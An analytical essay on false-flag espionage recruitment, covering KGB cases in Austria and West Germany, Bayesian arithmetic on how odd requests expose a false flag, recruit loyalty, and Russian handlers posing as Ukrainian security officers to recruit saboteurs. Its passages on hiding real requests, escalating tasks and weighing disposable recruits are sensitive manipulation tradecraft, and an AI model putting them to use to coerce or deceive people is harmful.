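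The false flag had worked, but it limited what Safo could ask for. According to The Interpreter, he could plausibly ask only about Austria's relations with the Eastern Bloc, while Moscow scarcely needed that information and most wanted to know about Austria's relations with the West. In Weiss's summary, by contrast, Safo asked for reports on Austria's relations with the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, and on pro-German officials in the foreign ministry. Most of what he received concerned Austrian attitudes towards Germany, and he could not press for more on the East without raising suspicion.

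Both accounts attribute gaps in the KGB's intelligence to the false flag, but they differ on what was missing. The Interpreter's version is hard to reconcile with Weiss's report that the Adviser became more valuable to the KGB when he took charge of Eastern European affairs. Bonn might also have been interested in what Austria was telling Washington or London. It had less reason to ask a spy about Austria's dealings with West Germany, since it was a party to them. Neither account mentions Safo making a request that the Adviser found odd, so Safo may have asked for less than the Adviser would have accepted.

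### Dropping the flag

The KGB decided it could get more from the Adviser only by telling him whom he was working for. It considered arranging a posting for him at the Austrian embassy in Moscow, giving him a new handler, or threatening him with evidence of his spying. But in Moscow he could turn to the other Austrian diplomats, and if a threat failed, he could expose both Safo and the new handler. Safo therefore set out to change the Adviser's opinions first.

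He started complaining that the BND was full of former Nazis and did not appreciate his sacrifices. He faked dark moods and drunken fits of remorse, and called West Germany a servant of American capital. This went on for several months according to The Interpreter, and for a year according to Weiss. The Adviser lost much of his faith in the BND, but in The Interpreter's account he never fully sided with the Soviets.

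Safo made the disclosure in a safe house, with a KGB colonel named Popov who spoke excellent Bavarian German. Safo told the Adviser that he had gone over to the Russians and given them all his files, including the Adviser's reports. This was another lie, because Safo had worked for Moscow from the start. The two men then played the edited tape and explained that the BND had received no reports in the Adviser's name. The Adviser presumably understood that the BND had no reason to protect someone who had apparently turned it down, while the Soviets had a thick file of his work. After five hours he agreed to become a Soviet agent.

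He then missed his meetings. KGB surveillance found that he had taken to his bed and stayed away from work for five days, and that he had not gone to Austrian intelligence. According to the essay, he was willing to learn about the Soviet "worldview", but in Weiss's summary he asked to be spared political instruction because he was helping only under blackmail, and the KGB agreed. He was still working for the KGB at the end of the training text.

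After the disclosure, the KGB could make requests that did not fit the false flag, but neither account describes anything it obtained as a result. It was also now blackmailing a man who had volunteered for pay. A 1969 KGB teaching text, summarised in The Interpreter's *Notes on Recruitment of Agents' Networks* (2018), warns that a person recruited with compromising material cannot be considered reliable, especially if he is hostile to socialist countries. Some such recruits agree to cooperate and then report the approach to their own counterintelligence. The KGB also lost Safo, its agent inside the BND, who disappeared by way of Canada and went home, although he had wanted to retire anyway. Weiss wonders whether ordinary diplomacy might have served the Soviets better.

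Nobody can check the story, because the names are false. Jan Neuman, a former officer of the FSB (one of the KGB's successors) who defected to the United States, told The Interpreter that the manual was genuine and that the academy where he had trained still used it. But he could not vouch for conversations in Austria decades earlier. The limit on requests is one of the more credible parts of the story because it is an admission of weakness.

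### Which requests are useful

A request to a false-flag recruit is useful only if the sponsor needs the answer, the recruit can supply it, and the country or organization the recruiter claims to represent would ask for it. The last condition does not apply in ordinary recruitment.

Suppose a clerk in a trade ministry can obtain 100 kinds of document, of which the sponsor, a foreign army's intelligence service, needs 40 (all the numbers in this example are invented). The clerk thinks he works for a Swiss bank, which would plausibly ask for 30. If the bank's interests are unrelated to the army's, about 12 of those 30 will be documents the army needs, and the sponsor can't believably request the other 28 it needs. If the sponsor posed as an organization with interests closer to the army's, it might be able to request 25 of the 40. A false flag that makes more requests believable helps only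 if those requests cover more of the documents the sponsor needs.

Twelve documents are less than a third of the 40 the clerk could have supplied if the army had recruited him openly, but they are better than none if he would have refused to work for the army.

Now suppose that the army wants a document outside the range, a list of export licences for weapons parts. The clerk is 95 percent sure that he works for a bank and sees a 5 percent chance that he works for a foreign intelligence service. He thinks there is a 2 percent chance that a bank would make this request, and a 40 percent chance that an intelligence service would. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, is easiest to use with odds:

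new odds = old odds × (chance that the flag would ask ÷ chance that the alternative would ask)

Before the request, the odds are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, in favour of the bank. The request multiplies them by 2/40, or one twentieth, so the new odds are 0.95 to 1. The clerk's confidence in the bank falls from 95 percent to about 49 percent after this one request.

Ordinary requests slowly restore the clerk's confidence that the handler works for a bank. If a bank is one and a half times as likely as an intelligence service to ask for a tariff schedule, the handler needs to make eight such requests in a row to bring that confidence back to 95 percent.

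The damage also depends on how firmly the clerk believed in the flag at first. The table shows his confidence after one, two and three equally suspicious requests.

| Confidence at the start | After one request | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 49% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 71% | 11% |

A very trusting clerk hardly reacts to the first request, even though it lowers his odds that the handler is who he claims to be from 999:1 to about 50:1. The handler may conclude that such questions are safe, but the deception will fail after two more.

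Real recruits don't calculate like this, and someone who needs the money may prefer not to think about it. The table also counts each request as separate evidence, although a good explanation for the first might also explain the later ones. The handler could say, for example, that the bank is considering a loan to a factory that makes the parts. If this raises the chance that a bank would make the request from 2 to 10 percent, the clerk's confidence falls only to about 83 percent. Safo could perhaps have told the Adviser that Bonn was worried about what Austria was promising the Americans. Such explanations become part of the legend, and the handler has to remember them and keep them consistent.

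### Choosing a flag that fits

A sponsor can avoid much of the problem by posing as an organization that would plausibly make the same requests. The North African consulate employee, for example, helped to hide what was probably surveillance equipment. He thought he was working for the local counterintelligence service, which might well have given him the same task. KGB officers could also make a wide range of believable requests when they posed as West German nationalists to recruit a source inside the BND. Espionage History Archive's *Operation Scorpion* (2015) takes this case from the memoirs of the Soviet general Yuri Drozdov.

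But the flag that makes the most useful range of requests believable may not be the one that attracts the candidate. An American intelligence officer would have had good reason to ask the Adviser about Austria's relations with West Germany. The Adviser, however, was attached to Germany, and Safo had appealed to him by saying that Germans had to help Germans.

The sponsor also must choose the flag before it knows everything it will want. Local counterintelligence was a good flag for hiding a device in a consulate. It would have been much less useful if the KGB had later wanted the same employee to find out about American plans for a distant country.

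If the requests fit the false flag well enough, the sponsor may never need to reveal itself. The blog Cold War Vignettes (2025) describes "Krüger", who met his contacts every month in a restaurant in his home town and apparently thought he was informing British intelligence. He was working for the Stasi and the KGB. According to a man named Mueller, they never told him. The Stasi ended the operation after Gundarev, who knew that the KGB had previously controlled Krüger, defected to the West.

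Krüger is a weak counterexample to the claim that a false flag must eventually be disclosed. The account of what he knew relies on Mueller, who was himself unsure who had first recruited him. The sponsors may also have settled for whatever a British officer could believably request.

### Broad curiosity

Some flags give the handler an excuse to ask about almost anything. An oil company might want to know about a country's unions, its next budget or its president's health. A research institute could ask for even more and describe it as background research. With secretaries and other office staff, the KGB had its best results under business flags like these, according to The Interpreter's notes on the 1988 overview.

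The Adviser's case also offers some support for broad flags. While the Adviser thought Safo was only a journalist, he talked freely about Austrian politics, including the plans for union with Germany. Reporters can be curious about every part of a government, whereas an intelligence service has priorities. Once Safo spoke for the BND, the Adviser knew he was spying and accepted regular assignments, but Safo may have lost some freedom to ask what he liked.

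A company may be interested in many subjects, but often not in much depth. It may want to know whether a minister will approve a contract, but it has no obvious use for an embassy's codes or a microphone in the ambassador's office. It also has to make a profit, so a recruit may become suspicious if it keeps paying for papers that no business could use. The 1988 overview gives no figures for its "best results" and doesn't compare what recruits supplied under different flags. One secretary gave a supposed European firm information "of interest" to the KGB, but the notes don't specify what it was.

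### Hiding the real request

A handler can also bury the item he wants among others that someone working under that flag would naturally request. The army's officer could ask the clerk for the ministry's whole export file instead of the page on weapons parts. Better still, he could avoid making any suspicious request by asking for anything interesting about next year's trade and hoping that the licences turn up.

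The experiments by Neequaye and colleagues suggest why this might work and why it is unreliable. Broad questions make people consider a wider range of information, so the clerk might include the licences. But he has to guess what the bank wants, and he may feel sure that it has no interest in weapons. If the officer needs a particular fact, he will eventually have to ask for it.

Padding also makes the work more dangerous. If the clerk copies ten documents so that the army can get one, he spends ten times as long at the photocopier, where a colleague may notice him. The important item can still stand out despite the padding. The general questions in Tricycle's list did little to disguise how much more detail the Germans wanted about Pearl Harbor. A handler can make the same mistake by asking follow-up questions about only one of the ten documents. To avoid it, he has to discuss the other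 nine with the same interest, month after month, even though his service will discard them.

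## Whom a deceived recruit is loyal to

A recruit who finds every request believable can still stop coming to meetings, sell his documents to someone else or confess to a colleague. One objection to false-flag recruitment is that deceived recruits are especially likely to do these things, because they have no real loyalty to the party they serve.

A false-flag recruit can have several loyalties, if loyalty means being willing to continue the work, and keep it secret, when that becomes difficult or dangerous. He may be loyal to the flag, because he believes in its cause or thinks he owes it obedience. He may be loyal to the handler, whom he has come to like or love. He may be attached only to the money, which is hardly loyalty in the usual sense but does keep people working. He has no loyalty to the true sponsor, because he doesn't know he is working for it. He may think well of the sponsor,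 as the Adviser did when he said he "respected" the Soviet Union, but that isn't why he hands over documents.

The objection is true by definition when it concerns loyalty to the sponsor, but it is an open question for everything else. The sponsor needs accurate reports and silence, and a recruit loyal to the supposed employer may supply both. The last column of the table is mostly inferred, because few recruits are known to have learned the truth.

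| What holds the recruit | What usually ends it | Likely effect of learning the truth |
|---|---|---|
| The flag | He loses faith in the cause | He turns against the sponsor, if it is the flag's enemy |
| The handler | The handler leaves, or the relationship cools | He may or may not forgive the lie |
| The money | He stops needing it, or someone offers more | He may continue, perhaps at a higher price |

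### Why the KGB trusted believers most

In the 1969 teaching text that The Interpreter summarised, the KGB sorted recruits by three kinds of motive: political conviction, money, and "moral-psychological" motives, which included love, envy, vanity, revenge and the threat of exposure. It considered recruits who acted from conviction the most reliable. It trusted paid recruits less and thought they needed constant political education, and it didn't consider people held by compromising material reliable at all.

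The summary contains no figures to support this ranking, and a communist service had an obvious reason to think that communists made the best spies. Some of the KGB's most valuable sources don't fit this pattern. Ames first went to the Soviet embassy for money. Heinz Felfe, who spied for Moscow inside the BND, was a veteran of Nazi intelligence whom the KGB recruited through a former colleague, Hans Clemens. A CIA study of the case attributes the two men's spying to money, a wish for revenge on the Americans and a desire to be on the stronger side.

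Still, the KGB had a plausible reason for preferring believers. It explained in 1988 that an ideological recruiter agent acts decisively because he is thinking of "the common cause" and not of practical advantage. Such recruiters knew they worked for Moscow. A recruit who believes in a false flag may be just as decisive, but he has no common cause with the sponsor, who is often working against what the recruit believes in.

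This makes his loyalty harder to maintain. The KGB taught socialism to doubtful recruits, and it criticised officers who paid attention to a recruit's politics at the start but later let the subject drop. A handler who claims to represent a European bank can't teach socialism. One who claims to represent a political movement can talk politics at every meeting, but he has to teach the movement's politics, and the better he does so, the more firmly the recruit supports the movement instead of the service he actually works for.

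A recruit's loyalty to the cause he thinks he is serving also makes discovery more dangerous. A nationalist who learns that he has been spying for Moscow has a political reason to go to the authorities, as well as his anger at being fooled. Someone who only wanted the money has less reason to, although he may be frightened to find that he has committed a more serious crime than he thought.

### A secretary with better prospects

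The secretary who gave information to a supposed European firm simply lost interest. She was an American, called "L" in the KGB's 1988 overview. The local businessman who recruited her for the KGB had found that she disliked depending on her relatives for money. He told his KGB handler that he and L were lovers.

Then L had the chance of a profitable marriage and lost interest in the businessman. When the KGB looked into what had gone wrong, he admitted that he had invented the affair out of male pride. The KGB concluded that his dishonesty had disrupted the operation.

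That explanation is incomplete, because L had a money problem and was going to solve it by marrying, whatever the businessman told his handler. His lie instead did harm by making the KGB think L was attached to both the money and the man, when at most she was attached to the money. If its officers had known this, they could have tried to give her another reason to stay, or at least asked for the most important documents first.

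The false flag probably didn't cause her to leave either. A secretary who knowingly sold secrets to the Soviet Union to escape her relatives would have had the same reason to stop once she was engaged to a rich man. Wippl estimates that most recruits of every kind eventually drop out.

But posing as a European firm did leave the KGB with few ways to influence L other than money. A firm could not appeal to her politics, and it could not easily threaten her, because it would no longer look like a firm if it blackmailed a secretary. To threaten her with exposure, the KGB would probably have had to reveal itself to an American who had just become less dependent on it.

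She at least left quietly, as far as The Interpreter's notes on the overview show. The KGB advised its officers that a recruitment based on money was easier to break off than one based on psychological motives or compromising material. Weak attachment can therefore help a sponsor that needs a source only briefly.

### Loyalty to a handler

If the businessman had been telling the truth about the affair, L might have stayed longer. The KGB thought closeness between a recruiter and his recruit made both work better, and its 1969 text describes how an officer could create it deliberately.

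"Claude", a journalist who worked for Soviet intelligence, had orders to study "Zhanna", an ambassador's young, single secretary. He took her to dances and restaurants until she fell in love with him. Then he began to see her less. He told her that he loved her but that his journalism was suffering, and hinted that they could meet more often if she showed him material she handled at work.

The KGB presented this case as an example of recruitment through emotion. It was also very close to a false flag, since Zhanna had every reason to think the documents would help Claude's career and no apparent reason to suspect Moscow was involved. But her motive hardly depended on that belief. As long as she wanted to see Claude, she didn't have to admire his newspaper or even find it very likely that a reporter needed so many embassy papers.

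Such a recruit is loyal to one person, so the sponsor can't easily pass her to a new handler, the normal last step of the recruitment cycle. If Claude fell ill or lost his nerve, the KGB would have nobody else Zhanna would do this for. The summary of the 1969 text doesn't record whether she ever agreed.

### Silence from fear

The consulate employee who thought he was helping local counterintelligence had a stronger reason to keep his secret. He was a local man with a technical job. His recruiter was a real officer of that service, but the KGB had recruited the officer too, and he knew he was working for Moscow.

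When the Americans discovered what he had helped to hide, they tried hard to find out who was responsible, but the employee did not betray the officer who had recruited him. The KGB attributed his silence to fear of what the local intelligence services would do to him.

This case counts against the idea that deceived recruits are unreliable. The employee kept quiet during an American investigation, the situation a sponsor worries about most. He had no known enthusiasm for the local service, but the KGB, by posing as that service, could rely on his fear that it would punish him.

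Fear of this kind might also survive discovery of the deception better than belief does. A nationalist loses his reason for working when he finds out that the nationalist movement is imaginary. If the employee had learned the truth, he would still have faced a real counterintelligence officer from the local security service who could have him arrested, and he would have had to explain to that officer's superiors why he had helped the Soviet Union.

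The case shows less than the KGB's satisfaction with it suggests. The employee helped with only one operation, and fear keeps people quiet more reliably than it makes them work hard. A frightened source can obey every instruction and never volunteer anything. The KGB's explanation is also a guess about his motives, presumably based on what the recruiting officer told it. The employee may have stayed silent because he thought he had done his patriotic duty, or because the Americans would have dismissed him if he confessed.

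### The baron's secret circle

Drozdov's operation against the BND is the best-known evidence that a false flag can inspire real commitment. Drozdov ran the KGB's "illegals", officers living abroad under false identities. The German magazine Focus interviewed him about his memoirs in 1995, and Espionage History Archive published a translation of its article.

In the late 1960s the KGB wanted a replacement for Felfe, whom the West Germans had caught. It knew that the BND had taken in former officers of Hitler's security services and that many people at its headquarters in Pullach, near Munich, still believed in a Greater Germany. Drozdov planned to recruit such people in the name of their own beliefs.

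In 1970 Heidrun Hofer, a 30-year-old BND secretary, met an attractive man who called himself Hans Puschke. Her father had been a captain in the Wehrmacht (Nazi Germany's armed forces), and Puschke told her he had joined a group of former Wehrmacht officers in South America who planned to found a right-wing conservative organisation in Germany. He said information from the BND would help them. Hofer supplied secret material on missile positions, NATO plans and West Germany's crisis plans. She also gave the KGB an idea of which colleagues might join the group.

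One of them was a BND officer of about 35 whose father had held a senior rank in the Wehrmacht. In 1972 a supposed member of the group brought him to Innsbruck, Austria, to meet its leader, "Baron von Hohenstein". The baron was Drozdov, who spoke fluent German and had taken acting courses as part of his intelligence training. In a KGB safe house they discussed how the new recruit, now code-named "D-104", would send documents from Pullach. Drozdov recalled that the officer was plainly proud to have joined the conspiracy. As they parted, Drozdov sent greetings to the officer's father, with a message urging him to stay true to his oath to the Führer.

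The translated article gives two dates for Hofer's arrest, shortly before Christmas 1967 and December 1976. The first is impossible because she didn't meet Puschke until 1970, and the last two digits may have been swapped. If 1976 is right, she served the imaginary officers for about six years. The operation ended because a defector's information led to her arrest, not because she lost faith or sold her secrets elsewhere. During questioning in Munich she jumped from a sixth-floor window and was so badly injured that prosecutors never brought charges. The article doesn't say whether she had learned who Puschke worked for, and she may have jumped for other reasons, such as the prospect of a treason trial.

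It is hard to tell how much of Hofer's loyalty was to the cause Puschke claimed to serve and how much was to Puschke himself. Focus called him a "Romeo", the usual term for a male agent who seduces women with access to secrets, and she might have brought him documents for almost any cause he named. The two motives probably supported each other, because the story about the officers let Hofer, a soldier's daughter, feel that she was doing something honourable for the man she loved.

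D-104's case is better evidence of conviction, since Drozdov mentions neither romance nor money in it. But the only account of D-104's pride comes from Drozdov, who deceived him. Drozdov wrote his memoirs for KGB colleagues and had good reason to enjoy the story. Focus raised the possibility that he wanted to mislead Western services, and a former CIA specialist on the Eastern Bloc suggested that the KGB's old guard might be taking revenge on the BND. According to Drozdov, nobody had exposed D-104 by 1995. He also claimed that Hofer was there only to protect this more important source, but he had a motive to say so, because it made losing Hofer look less serious.

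If the story is true, the KGB dissolved the false circle of officers when the West Germans arrested Hofer. By then, according to the article, D-104 had "long known" what organisation he was really in, though Drozdov doesn't explain how he found out. The KGB told him that if he behaved quietly, nothing would happen to him. The BND was pleased to have caught Hofer and did not suspect there was anyone else.

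D-104, who had joined from nationalist conviction, discovered that he was serving Moscow and apparently did not report it. His case is a counterexample to the prediction that recruits who believe in the flag will turn against the sponsor. But he could hardly have gone to his superiors without admitting that he had portrayed them as fools and given away their secrets, and the KGB's assurance sounds much like a threat. The Adviser continued under similar pressure after his own disclosure. On the KGB's 1969 ranking, D-104 began among the most reliable recruits and, unless his politics changed, ended among the least reliable.

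### Believers and bribed recruits

Hofer and D-104 suggest, in reply to the original objection, that a sincere believer in a false flag may be more committed than someone who knows whom he works for and does it for money. L left when she no longer needed the firm. D-104, as Drozdov described him, wanted to belong to something, and a better salary would not have replaced that sense of belonging.

East Germany may have had recruits who did not think they were working for it. A 1992 essay in Zwie-Gespräch, a German periodical about the Stasi and its legacy, considered how the reunified country should judge people who had spied for the East, including sources of this kind. These sources may have believed they were helping a foreign service friendly to West Germany, or a respected West German institution, and have acted mainly from ideals. The essay's author thought they could be accused of careless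 good faith at most.

The essay gives no names or cases here, and its author was arguing for leniency, so he had a reason to emphasise ideals. Elsewhere in Zwie-Gespräch he writes that many West Germans who knowingly helped the East had ideals of their own. They didn't have to admire the East German system, and some acted because they dreaded a war or feared that each side would misjudge the other. A service could therefore find idealists, not only mercenaries, among knowing recruits.

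Recruits who knew whom they were working for had another reason to be discreet, because they knew they could go to prison. Herbstritt (2017), a historian of the Stasi, writes that its West German informants all served more or less voluntarily and knew from the start that they were breaking the law. This can't be true of anyone who thought he was advising a respected West German institution, so such people were probably few, or Herbstritt was not thinking of them. Someone who thinks he is doing a respectable institute a favour may mention it to friends over lunch. D-104 at least knew that he was in a conspiracy, though he was wrong about who was behind it.

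Nobody can settle the comparison with statistics because, as Müller-Enbergs notes in *Motivation for Intelligence-Service Work*, there are hardly any published empirical studies of why people spy. But a simple calculation with invented numbers shows what the answer depends on.

Suppose a bribed clerk who knows who the sponsor is has a 25 percent chance of quitting each year, so he lasts four years on average. A clerk who has been deceived about the sponsor has only a 10 percent chance a year of quitting for ordinary reasons, but the sponsor also loses him if he discovers the truth.

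| Believer's yearly chance of discovering the truth | Average length of service |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 years |
| 5% | about 7 years |
| 17% | about 4 years |
| 30% | less than 3 years |

The believer is the better recruit if his chance of discovering the truth is below about 17 percent a year. The top row also applies to a clerk who believes in the true sponsor, since he has nothing to discover. This clerk is a better recruit than either of the other two, which helps explain why East German foreign intelligence preferred recruits who knew whom they served.

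The calculation treats every departure as equally bad, which favours the believer. A bribed clerk who quits has usually lost interest or found money elsewhere, and he has good reason to say nothing. A believer who learns the truth may describe his handler to the police. His own guilt may instead keep him quiet and even at work, as it perhaps did with D-104, but then the sponsor is relying on the kind of pressure that the KGB itself distrusted. The Zwie-Gespräch article likewise dismissed blackmail as professionally unsound.

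The danger is smaller if the recruit and the true sponsor have a common enemy. The KGB's 1969 text describes "Shmidt", an émigré and head designer at an artillery factory, who hated both communism and German militarism. An openly Soviet trade official gradually persuaded him that opposing German militarism meant working with the communists, and Shmidt handed over a type of ammunition he had designed. A recruit with such views who had first helped under a false flag might have forgiven the deception. A Palestinian who thought he was reporting on the Americans for a Palestinian organisation might not have minded much that Moscow was reading his reports.

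But recruits like these are often people whom the sponsor could have persuaded openly, given time and a chance to meet them. A false flag is most useful with a candidate who would never knowingly work for the sponsor, and that candidate is also the most likely to feel betrayed when he learns whom he has been working for.

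## Asking for more over time

A recruit who is devoted to his flag and finds all its questions natural may still refuse a more dangerous request. *Escalation* means moving a recruit from small or safe requests to larger or riskier ones, which is different from asking about a wider range of subjects. Suppose the clerk who thinks he works for a Swiss bank has been copying tariff schedules, and his handler now asks him to take the original files home overnight. The subject hasn't changed, but he is much more likely to go to prison. If the handler instead asked for a copy of one page about weapons parts, the subject would be odd for a bank, but the danger would be the same as before.

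In Ukraine and Russia, people have gone from answering a phone call to committing arson or attempted murder within weeks or months, for callers who claimed to belong to their own country's security service. This happened despite a good argument that a false flag makes escalation harder. A recruit who takes bigger risks wants more from his employer in return, and the employer he thinks he has can't provide it because it doesn't know he exists.

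### Why handlers start small

A handler can use a small task to learn about a recruit. A man who won't photograph a checkpoint is unlikely to plant a bomb, and his handler loses little by finding this out early. Ukraine's security service (SSU, or SBU in Ukrainian) describes a deserter who was hiding in Kyiv. His Russian handler gave him what the SSU calls a "test task", scouting checkpoints and other military positions in the city. Shortly afterwards, the handler sent him to Zaporizhzhia to build a bomb. The SSU found the parts in his lodgings, and a court sentenced him to 15 years.

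Small tasks also compromise the recruit. Someone who has photographed military positions for a stranger may already have broken the law, so he has a reason to avoid the police even if his handler never threatens him.

Gradually increasing requests also sort people by how far they are willing to go. Suppose a handler asks 1,000 people to photograph a building and 100 agree. Ten of those later burn a car, and one agrees to kill somebody. Each task may have made that person more willing to do the next, but the numbers would be the same if nobody had changed and each person had stopped at a limit he had from the start. Published case histories nearly always begin with someone whom the police caught at the last step, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

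### The foot-in-the-door effect

Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance without Pressure*, reported two experiments on whether agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. They called this the foot-in-the-door technique. In one experiment, they asked housewives a few questions about household soap, and a few days later asked whether a team of men could spend two hours listing everything in their cupboards. About 53 percent agreed, compared with 22 percent of women who heard only the second request. In the other experiment, the effect appeared even when different people made the two requests.

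Later work found a weaker effect. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, combined the published experiments and found a correlation of only 0.17 between hearing a small request first and agreeing to the large one, even in the best conditions. If half of all participants agree overall, that means about 58 percent agree after a small request and 42 percent agree without one. When researchers repeated the original experiment in Poland and Ukraine, they found the effect in only one country in 2003 and in neither in 2013.

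A difference of that size roughly doubles the odds of agreement. Nobody has shown that the doubling carries over to serious crime. If it did, the share of people who would commit a given act would rise from one in 1,000, if asked directly, to two in 1,000. This could matter to a handler who contacts thousands of people, but the effect is far too small to turn an ordinary person into an assassin.

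The effect also depends on conditions that fit espionage poorly. Dillard and colleagues found that it required a prosocial topic, one where people feel they are helping others, and that it depended on whether the first request came with an incentive. The usual explanation is that people who help once begin to see themselves as helpful, and that payment weakens this by giving them another reason for what they did. However, the meta-analysis did not find the link this explanation predicts between the effort of the first request and the size of the effect. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, found that people were less willing than a control group to agree to the larger request when the same person made it immediately after the small one.

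A teenager whom a stranger pays to photograph cars meets neither condition for the foot-in-the-door effect, because he is not helping anyone and has been paid from the start. Fear, debt and the sorting of recruits are better explanations if his tasks grow. Someone who thinks he is helping the police catch a criminal at least believes his task is prosocial. But no experiment has used arson as the second request, so the research only weakly supports the foot-in-the-door explanation in either case.

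### Proof, protection and a meeting

When the danger grows, a sensible recruit starts to ask questions. He may want proof that his handler really speaks for the organisation, or a meeting with someone senior. Above all he wants to know what will happen to him if the police come.

A sponsor that recruits under its own name can sometimes meet an agent's request for more, for example by offering refuge in its own country. In *Parubii's assassination was planned for year*, Bodnia (2026) interviewed Andrii Shvets, the SSU's head of investigations, about the man accused of killing the Ukrainian politician Andriy Parubiy in Lviv. The man knew he was dealing with Russians. He was supposed to travel to the Khmelnytskyi region and wait for instructions, and he hoped to reach Russia through Moldova. Russia failed to get him out, and the SSU arrested him while he waited.

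A sponsor posing as a Swiss bank can't plausibly offer a clerk a new passport and can't ask the real bank to hire him a lawyer. This puts a false flag at a disadvantage, though a smaller one than it first appears. The KGB gave D-104 a meeting by having a general play a baron. Safo promised the Adviser that his family could move to West Germany if necessary, and the KGB didn't have to arrange anything unless the Adviser tried to hold it to the promise. Forged papers can stand in for proof. The main difficulty is protection, which the sponsor can promise under any flag but can rarely provide without revealing itself.

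### What it costs to ask

When a false-flag recruit reaches the limit of what he will readily do, the sponsor can choose not to ask for more. It keeps the source but goes without the riskier material, which it would also have lacked if it had never recruited him.

The sponsor can also ask anyway, and whether this makes sense depends mostly on how much the recruit is worth afterwards. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a clerk supplies documents worth one point a month and should last another two years, so his future work is worth 24 points. A dangerous extra task would bring 10 points, but there is a 40 percent chance that he will refuse and break off contact. Asking him would bring an expected 0.6 × (10 + 24), or about 20 points, which is less than the 24 from leaving him alone. For a stranger worth only one point apart from the task, asking would bring an expected 0.6 × (10 + 1), or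 6.6 points, compared with one point for not asking.

A handler with disposable recruits will therefore push for more in situations where a patient service with a good source would hold back. This calculation leaves out the risk to the handler if the recruit goes to the police. Safo lived in Austria and could have gone to prison, whereas a handler working from another country through a messaging app would lose only an account.

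The sponsor's remaining choice is to disclose who it is. It can then offer its own protection and ask for what it really wants, but it can lose everyone who agreed only because of the false flag. The KGB kept the Adviser only by blackmail.

### Recruits who knew and recruits who didn't ask

Recruitment over the internet has given handlers many more disposable recruits. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, counted 34 sabotage attacks in Europe in 2024, nearly three times as many as in 2023, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainians think their own security service is calling—it's Russia recruiting saboteurs* (2026). Poland's internal security agency calls the people who carry out such work "low-cost agents" and thinks some don't know they are serving Russia. Elsewhere in Europe, handlers usually offer recruits money over Telegram or blackmail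 them. In several Baltic cases, Russians caught Estonian smugglers at the border and pressed them to spy.

The numbers are larger in Ukraine. The SSU's *The FSB will become anyone to make you a traitor* (2026), part of a campaign against recruitment by the FSB and other Russian services for arson, sabotage and terrorism, reports more than 300 recorded acts in 2026. An SSU adviser, Olena Semykina, said in February that the service prevented 80 percent of sabotage and terrorist attacks and that its chatbot for reporting recruiters had received about 18,000 messages, according to LB.ua's *Russia recruits elderly people for sabotage in Ukraine* (2026). Nobody outside the SSU can check the 80 percent figure. The 18,000 messages suggest that many people recognise and report approaches, but some will be duplicates or mistakes, and people who just hang up aren't counted.

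Some recruits knew whom they were serving or had good reason to guess. Parubiy's accused killer held pro-Russian views and had met Russian military intelligence online while looking for his son, a Ukrainian soldier missing near Bakhmut. He reported on military trains and bases. When his contacts asked which well-known politicians lived in Lviv, he named Parubiy, offered to follow him and then, according to Shvets, said he could kill him. He received about $3,000 to $4,000 for expenses, and after his arrest he tried to send his handler advice on avoiding his mistakes. The FSB noticed another man because of his anti-Ukrainian comments on Telegram. The SSU says he burned an officer's pick-up truck, then rented a flat and collected a pistol for a murder.

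Others worked for an anonymous paymaster, and not necessarily under a false flag. An unemployed woman in Kharkiv answered a Telegram channel offering "easy money" and built a remote-controlled bomb. A 15-year-old courier delivered it, and the explosion killed him and a National Guard soldier. The SSU reports that a court sentenced her to 12 years. Ten people who moved money to Parubiy's accused killer by buying cryptocurrency did not know what it was for, according to Shvets.

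Handlers can also avoid escalation by lying about the task. A Russian court sentenced Darya Trepova to almost three decades in prison for a bombing that killed a pro-war blogger. She said she thought she was handing him a listening device, Kyiv Post reported, but prosecutors said she knew about the explosives. If she was telling the truth, she had agreed to a much smaller act than the one she carried out. The same is true of teenagers who thought they were delivering a parcel. Semykina said Russian handlers call such couriers "meat", follow their location and set off the bomb when they arrive. A handler who plans to kill a courier doesn't need to consider what protection the courier will want later. In the Ivano-Frankivsk region, the bombs that two teenagers were carrying blew up when the pair reached the spot their handler had chosen.

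A campaign can escalate without any one recruit being asked to do more. Shvets says Russian services began by paying for fires at recruitment centres and post offices and later used recruits, possibly different people, to carry bombs. Euromaidan Press describes a "structured" escalation from surveillance to terrorism, but the warning it reports, SSU (2026), only lists the tasks that callers demanded, without any claim that one recruit went through them in order.

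### Russian handlers posing as Ukrainian officers

The Ukrainian false-flag cases often begin with an accusation of a made-up crime. The caller claims to be an SSU or police officer and says the target bought medicine from an online shop that funds the Russian army. The target receives a forged summons by messaging app, and the caller then offers to drop the case in return for help. Shvets says the personal data apparently came from the records of a real shop in Kharkiv, so the caller can name the purchase and the amount. An early request may be only to photograph "an unscrupulous Ukrainian" who supposedly works for Russia.

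In July 2025 this method nearly led to the murder of Serhii Filimonov, commander of a Ukrainian battalion known as the Da Vinci Wolves. According to the SSU, a woman claiming to be one of its officers accused a veteran from the Dnipropetrovsk region of treason over a medicine order, then sent him a summons and an application form to join the service. She told him to go to Kyiv, rent a flat and watch Filimonov's car. She said Filimonov was a traitor who directed Russian missiles, and later blamed him for a heavy strike on the city. The veteran sent photographs and notes on Filimonov's movements. She then gave him the location of a weapons cache and finally ordered him to kill Filimonov. SSU officers arrested the veteran as he left the building with a loaded gun.

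As the tasks became far more serious, the veteran seems to have become more willing to do them. He had written that he would destroy the occupiers even if it meant his own death. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian law enforcement foils Russian plot* (2025) quotes the SSU as saying that he genuinely believed he was helping Ukraine. He seems very unlikely to have done any of this knowingly for Moscow.

The SSU was both the agency being impersonated and the one that arrested the veteran, and it has an interest in warning the public with a memorable story. But calling a suspect a sincere patriot doesn't help convict him. The SSU's announcement listed only a charge of illegal weapons possession, whereas a court convicted the deserter with the bomb parts in Zaporizhzhia of high treason. This difference is consistent with investigators believing the veteran. Semykina later mentioned a retired serviceman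 who sincerely thought he was working for Ukraine, though she may have meant the same man.

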